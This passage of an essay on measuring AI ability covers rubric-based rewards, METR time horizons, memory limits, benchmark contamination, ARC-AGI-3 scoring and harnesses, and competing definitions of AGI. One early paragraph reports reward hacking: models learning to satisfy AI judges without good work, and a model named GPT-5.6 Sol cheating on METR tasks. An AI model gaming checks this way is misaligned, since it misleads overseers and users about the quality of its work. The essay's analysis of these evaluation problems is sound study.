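But AI has also become much better at essays and business documents, which have no answer key. One reason is that companies also have people compare pairs of answers, then train models to favor the kind people prefer. This suggests that how long checking takes matters more than whether an answer key exists. A reader can compare two emails in a minute, but the experts in OpenAI's GDPval study spent more than an hour on each comparison. At that speed, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

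AI judges with rubrics offer a cheaper check. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_mc_m) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on questions about medicine and science. The results were better than when the judge gave only one overall score.

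A model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing good work, much as the BABEL generator satisfied essay-scoring programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may have a similar origin, since rewarding a model for passing a check can reinforce any method that passes it, but METR's figures don't prove that training caused the behaviour. The problem would be worse with a rubric for campaign plans, because nobody knows which criteria predict victory.

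The forum post *How to game the METR plot* is more sceptical of the METR trend. It argues that training on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning code would lengthen a model's horizon, because so many of METR's tasks are of those kinds. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress in 2025 took place. Gains from such training would still be real, but they would be a poor guide to performance on other tasks, such as writing history essays.

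### Limited memory

A model's *context window* is the most text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold the instructions, every document the agent opens, and the record of what it has done. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens is full after 200 steps. The software around the model then has to delete or summarise older material, and a summary may leave out an important detail, such as a client's decision to rule out a particular supplier.

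If memory is the problem, performance should decline during a session even when the work gets no harder, and a fresh start with good notes should restore it. Some research supports this. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models by giving them the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over a conversation. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, largely because the models made assumptions early and then relied on them.

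Running out of space can't explain that drop, because the conversations were short. The same is true of the AI systems that got worse during the War College exam, since an hour of speech is perhaps 9,000 words, which fits easily in a modern context window. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a more likely cause of some such declines. Models became more likely to make mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. A language model continues the text it has, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided this.

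The time-horizon data are some evidence against memory being the main limit. If agents failed mostly because their context windows filled up, the failure rate should rise as a task goes on, and k in Hamilton's formula should be above 1. It was below 1 for every model, although the mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a modest rise. Newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra also have less trouble with long texts, and the two rejected research papers failed mainly because of poor judgment rather than forgetfulness.

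### What nobody wrote down

A new employee can write good code on the first morning and still not know that the sales figures are wrong every January. A language model is in this position at the start of every job unless somebody gives it notes. Some of what it lacks is local fact, like the error in the January figures. Some is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't fully state, as when an editor senses that a chapter is too long. And some doesn't exist until somebody acts, such as how an enemy will respond to an attack or whether a client will like the second design.

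If this explanation is right, a written briefing should help a model a lot, a bigger model without one should still struggle, and so should a capable human newcomer. METR's description of its tests supports the last prediction. Its human testers, like the models, started with little or no background on each task, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

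METR's tasks leave out other parts of ordinary work. According to METR's own list of differences, quoted in Nathan Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph*, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake severely.

From data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Based on METR's trend, one would expect AI to do as well on tasks about 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so work that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could take one hour inside the company. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

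These estimates should be treated with caution. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, but the size of that adjustment is partly guesswork. The companies' employees also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may choose harder ones as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

Missing information explains much less of the failure on the benchmarks. AI failed most of the freelance projects even though it had the client's brief and files, and giving ChatGPT lecture notes barely improved its engineering reports in Illinois.

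### Were the exam scores inflated?

Perhaps the exam scores overstated AI's ability. The main suspicion is contamination, which means that the test material was in the system's training data. Public exams and benchmarks appear all over the internet, with model answers and discussion, and a system that has seen an answer in training can reproduce it without working anything out.

A developer can search the training data for the test questions, although a plain search misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't see the data, so they look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the questions. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare its scores on public questions with those on similar private ones, or on questions written after its training ended.

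METR's March analysis compared models' 50% horizons with and without its public tasks, which made up about 15% of the total. Removing them changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards, but cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks that required the model to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 seems to do well generally. METR suspects the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

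The evidence of contamination is firmer for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. AI companies long quoted it as a main measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer served this purpose, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI's auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never mentions. If those tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the original programmer's, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score only about 84%, and a higher score could be a sign of contamination. The benchmark could therefore overrate a model that remembered the answers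 and underrate one that solved the problems itself.

Contamination can't explain success on new questions. The War College examiners made up their follow-up questions during the conversation, and all four systems still passed. Astra has helped solve mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. Contamination is more plausible for particular benchmarks, especially old and famous ones, and it may account for a few points on many others. It also doesn't explain why long work is hard, because a system with inflated exam scores would be weaker than it looked on short and long tasks alike.

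### Which explanations are weakening?

Of the explanations for failure at longer work, the accumulation of errors is losing support fastest, at least for work that a program can check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with linking actions together than with single steps. That fairly described models that failed at most tasks longer than an hour, but it doesn't fit a model that can do a week's programming. Errors still matter when a job needs 99% reliability, but the data on performance at that level are very poor. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing results about equally well, yet Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon (the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time) at a twentieth of METR's figure.

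Memory limits also seem to be easing as context windows grow and agents keep better notes. Explanations based on judgment and missing information have held up better. If accumulating errors were the main obstacle, success on real company work should have grown about as fast as METR's time horizons, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicted.

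His data don't show whether the failures come from poor judgment or missing information, because real work usually lacks both a complete briefing and an automatic check. An AI company could investigate this with its own tasks by giving some agents everything an experienced employee knows about the project, others a program that tests their work as they go, and a third group both. If the briefing alone closed most of the gap, better note-taking would improve AI's performance at work more than another round of training.

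## What do passes and failures show about general intelligence?

A pupil who does well in an eighth-grade science exam will probably do fairly well in chemistry a year or two later, even though the exam contains little chemistry. The prediction works because pupils learn in broadly similar ways. A girl who can explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one has usually developed a habit of looking for causes, which will also help her in chemistry. Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. This exam is supposed to measure an understanding of science rather than a good memory for past exam papers.

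A machine can get the same mark as a pupil without learning the way pupils do. Aristo did very well on its exam questions but could hardly count, a combination no teacher would expect in a child. The same exam can therefore have high construct validity for pupils but low construct validity for machines.

### Hidden assumptions in human tests

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in The Yale Review that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions. One is that the person taking the test hasn't memorised thousands of books. Another is that people who have one skill also have similar ones. Someone who can do one kind of sum can nearly always do a slightly different kind, so an examiner needs to set only one.

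Researchers at Apple showed that the second assumption could fail for AI. They added details to school arithmetic problems that didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. All the models did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

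A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a 2018 neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one, and this could not be detected from its accuracy score.

The Apple study dates from 2025, and current models may well ignore its irrelevant detail about small kiwis, but Mitchell's general claim doesn't depend on that example. In 2026 AI helped to solve open problems in mathematics but still failed most freelance projects. Results on exams designed for people would not have predicted that combination.

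### The case for exams

Peter Clark, who led the Aristo project, and Oren Etzioni, who ran AI2 at the time, argued in 2016 that standardised exams should be an important part of any new measure of AI, though not the whole of it. Exams are easy to obtain, understand and score. Their questions also range from simple to hard, so they can show gradual progress, while the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail. Clark and Etzioni also thought a machine would need to understand language and have some model of the world to get high marks.

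The exams were a good way to track progress. Anyone who has been to school can follow Aristo's rise from failing fourth-grade questions in 2014 to getting most 12th-grade questions right five years later. It's less clear that the high marks required understanding, since the language models behind most of the improvement are hard to interpret.

School grades are also ordered by what is difficult for children. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on abstract puzzles, reports that a task's difficulty for people does not correlate with its difficulty for AI. That can't be true of every kind of task, because Aristo did worse on grade 12 science than on grade 8. But Aristo also had trouble with counting, which children learn early, so the order of the grades doesn't hold for every skill.

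### Skill and the speed of learning

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that general intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He therefore objects to measuring skill at all. If two pupils both score 90% on an exam, but one needed ten lessons and the other needed a hundred, Chollet would call the first more intelligent even though their scores are the same. A language model that has read more science than anyone could in a lifetime is an extreme case of the second pupil.

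A test of learning needs tasks that nobody could have prepared for. Chollet's first attempt was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The best program in a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the puzzles, and language models still did badly as they were trained on more text. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before they answered.

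The foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now suspects that developers weakened both this test and its successor, intentionally or not. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, so a new puzzle then closely resembles ones it has already seen. The puzzle files represent each colour as a number. The foundation's testers didn't mention ARC to Google's Gemini 3 or tell it which number meant which colour, but in its reasoning the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

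Chollet's definition has the same difficulty as his puzzles. To judge how efficiently a system learned something, we need to know how much relevant experience it already had, and AI companies rarely disclose this.

### People and machines on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of short puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

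level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

At release the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system could get about that score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in four of the 55 test games. Models that could pass university exams made almost no progress in games that most successful players finish within about 20 minutes. This strongly supported Chollet's view that skill on familiar tasks is weak evidence of an ability to learn new ones.

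The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a typical person could fail some of the others. The human figure h also comes only from people who completed the level, so slow players who gave up don't affect it. An AI is therefore compared with successful players, and one that scored 100% would probably do better than most individuals.

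AI scores then rose very quickly, from 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In another run, described below, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more exploration than people do.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 probably measure a narrower kind of learning than Chollet's definition of general intelligence covers, though his definition may still be right. If they measured general intelligence as he defines it, AI would have gone from almost none to roughly a human level in six months, and its other abilities should have changed dramatically too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the same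 as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's 7.8%.

They also measure only one kind of efficiency. Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

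### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's better-known figure is 99.9%. It comes from the same set of games on the same day, but with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model can retain.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to compress the record when it gets long. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". Memory seems to have mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move.

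Both scores are valid, but 62.7% is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. There is a good case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test.

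On the day OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the first AGI. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, but the foundation does not call the model AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new teacher has to learn to control a class without any of these advantages. Knoop concluded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

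### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The paper divides human thinking into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

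| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Tasks like those people proposed in 2016 (essays, science exams and military plans) make up only 4 of the 100 points here. Writing is worth 3 points, one each for sentences, paragraphs and essays. A model earns all three if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on the essay questions of the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants, without having memorised the answers. Science is worth 2 points, which a model can earn with top marks in two high-school subjects. Planning is worth 1 point, and the example is a holiday in three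 European cities rather than a military campaign. GPT-4 earned the points for essays and science but scored only 27% overall.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher because they are better at vision and unfamiliar puzzles, so 57% is not an estimate for AI in late 2026.

Adding up the points can hide a serious weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its worst part, and say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would fit the engine comparison better, and would give GPT-5 a zero. They sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile.

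They also warn about workarounds that make a system look more complete than it is, such as using a huge context window to make up for the lack of long-term memory. OpenAI's method of compressing the record of a game is arguably another, and if so, it partly explains Astra's 99.9%. I don't think that matters for a system that only has to finish a 20-minute game, but it might in a job that lasts a year.

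Mitchell's objection applies to this definition too. The ten abilities describe how people's scores correlate, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently. Tests for people also leave out abilities that all people have. Psychologists don't test whether an adult can keep working towards the same goal for several hours, but it makes sense to test this in an AI agent.

### Measuring useful work instead

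Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They found that the models with the highest ARC scores were often not the ones users preferred on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Nor did ARC scores reliably predict performance on practical tasks, such as picking out names and dates from a document. They propose measuring how well a model does across a wide range of tasks:

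generality = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q_nf_n

Each f is the model's performance on one task, from 0 to 1, and each q is that task's share of the total. Nobody has to decide whether the model is intelligent, and testers can add new tasks as people find new uses for AI.

But somebody has to choose the shares, and the result depends heavily on them. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on OpenAI's short office tasks and 2.5% on whole freelance projects. Its generality is about 64% if office tasks make up 90% of the work, and about 9% if freelance projects do. An employer can base the shares on the work the company does, but there's no obvious way to choose them for "the full range of cognitive tasks".

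Dhar and colleagues suggest a second measure, of whether a model succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty or only on scattered tasks. It is the inverse of how widely the model's successes spread along a scale from easy to hard. This measure makes sense only alongside the first, because a model that can do only easy tasks has a very narrow spread and so scores high. By their formula, a model that completes every task of up to an hour and nothing longer is eight times as "general" as one that completes everything up to four hours.

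This approach is the most helpful for someone deciding whether to use AI. But it can't replace Chollet's, because average performance on today's tasks doesn't show how a system will perform on a task nobody has thought of yet.

### What can one pass prove?

A single pass disproves the claim that no machine can do the task, but how much it says about general intelligence depends on how likely a system *without* general intelligence was to pass:

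odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if not general)

Suppose somebody in 2016 thought there was a 10% chance that a certain system had general intelligence. They believed a system with general intelligence would pass the science exam 95% of the time, and a system without it only 5% of the time. If the system passed, they should have raised their estimate to about 68%. But if systems without general intelligence pass 80% of the time, the same result raises the estimate only to about 12%.

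Aristo passed the exam's multiple-choice questions but failed at counting, which was independent evidence that it lacked general intelligence. Its pass therefore showed that a machine can answer those questions without general intelligence. After 2019, another system's pass on them was weak evidence of any broader ability.

### Do critics keep changing the test?

Many people who work on AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics say the test never mattered and propose a harder one. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". The critics reply that each pass shows what the test had missed. The calculation above supports this reply, provided there is separate evidence that the system lacks general intelligence. Without that evidence the argument is circular, because a critic who assumes that no machine is generally intelligent will take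 every pass as discrediting the test, and no result could change the critic's mind.

Critics have mostly been fair about the science exam. They can reasonably ask for the diagrams and written answers that Aristo skipped, because those were part of the original test. Requiring laboratory work is harder to justify, because New York no longer counts it towards its own pupils' marks.

The complaint is more justified for the essay. GPT-4's essays passed blind marking at the University of Reading, so anyone who now says that this isn't real writing has changed the test. But the essays also revealed a gap in the test. Teachers had treated a good essay as a sign that a student had found and read the sources, which was reasonable until a program could write one with invented references. A new test that checked the sources would be fair, as long as the people proposing it first admitted that the old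 claim was wrong.

ARC Prize changes its tests openly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation says it wants to measure the gap that remains. The gap will have closed when nobody can devise another such test. However, tests built from tasks that AI fails will produce low scores at first, no matter how much else AI can do, so the 0.50% score in March was not an estimate of how much of human intelligence AI had.

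ARC Prize also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so its position hasn't changed since Astra's result. But it had presented its leaderboard as a guide to how close AI is to human-level intelligence. If the low scores in March were evidence that AI was far from that level, the high scores in September are also evidence that it is closer. The foundation accepts this and calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

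### What can one failure prove?

AGI is supposed to match people at everything, so in principle one real failure at something people can do is enough to show that a system is not AGI. But it is hard to know whether a failure is real. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with a harness that retained its reasoning, so the earlier failure depended on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

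The format of a test can matter too. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, finished every level of all five. The comparison isn't exact, because the original games came from the easier public set and some of their spatial puzzles couldn't be put into words. Still, some of the model's trouble on the official test may have come from seeing the games rather than learning their rules.

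Testers can also give a system too much help. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that a harness built by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had developed the harness using a few of the public games, and some of what they learned about those games probably helped with the first game but not the second. Before concluding that a system can't do something, testers should at least test it with a decent memory and more than one format, without telling it how to solve the problem.

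A failure is also weaker evidence against general intelligence when many people fail the same test. In 2025, 56% of New York's fifth- and eighth-graders fell short of the proficient level in science, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. Suppose machines without it fall short 90% of the time, and we start by giving a particular machine a 50% chance of having it. If the machine falls short, that chance drops only to about 38%. On a task that just 5% of people fail, with the same 90% failure rate for machines without general intelligence, a failure would reduce the chance to about 5%. Failing to count the objects in Daniel's hands is therefore stronger evidence against general intelligence than failing the science exam.
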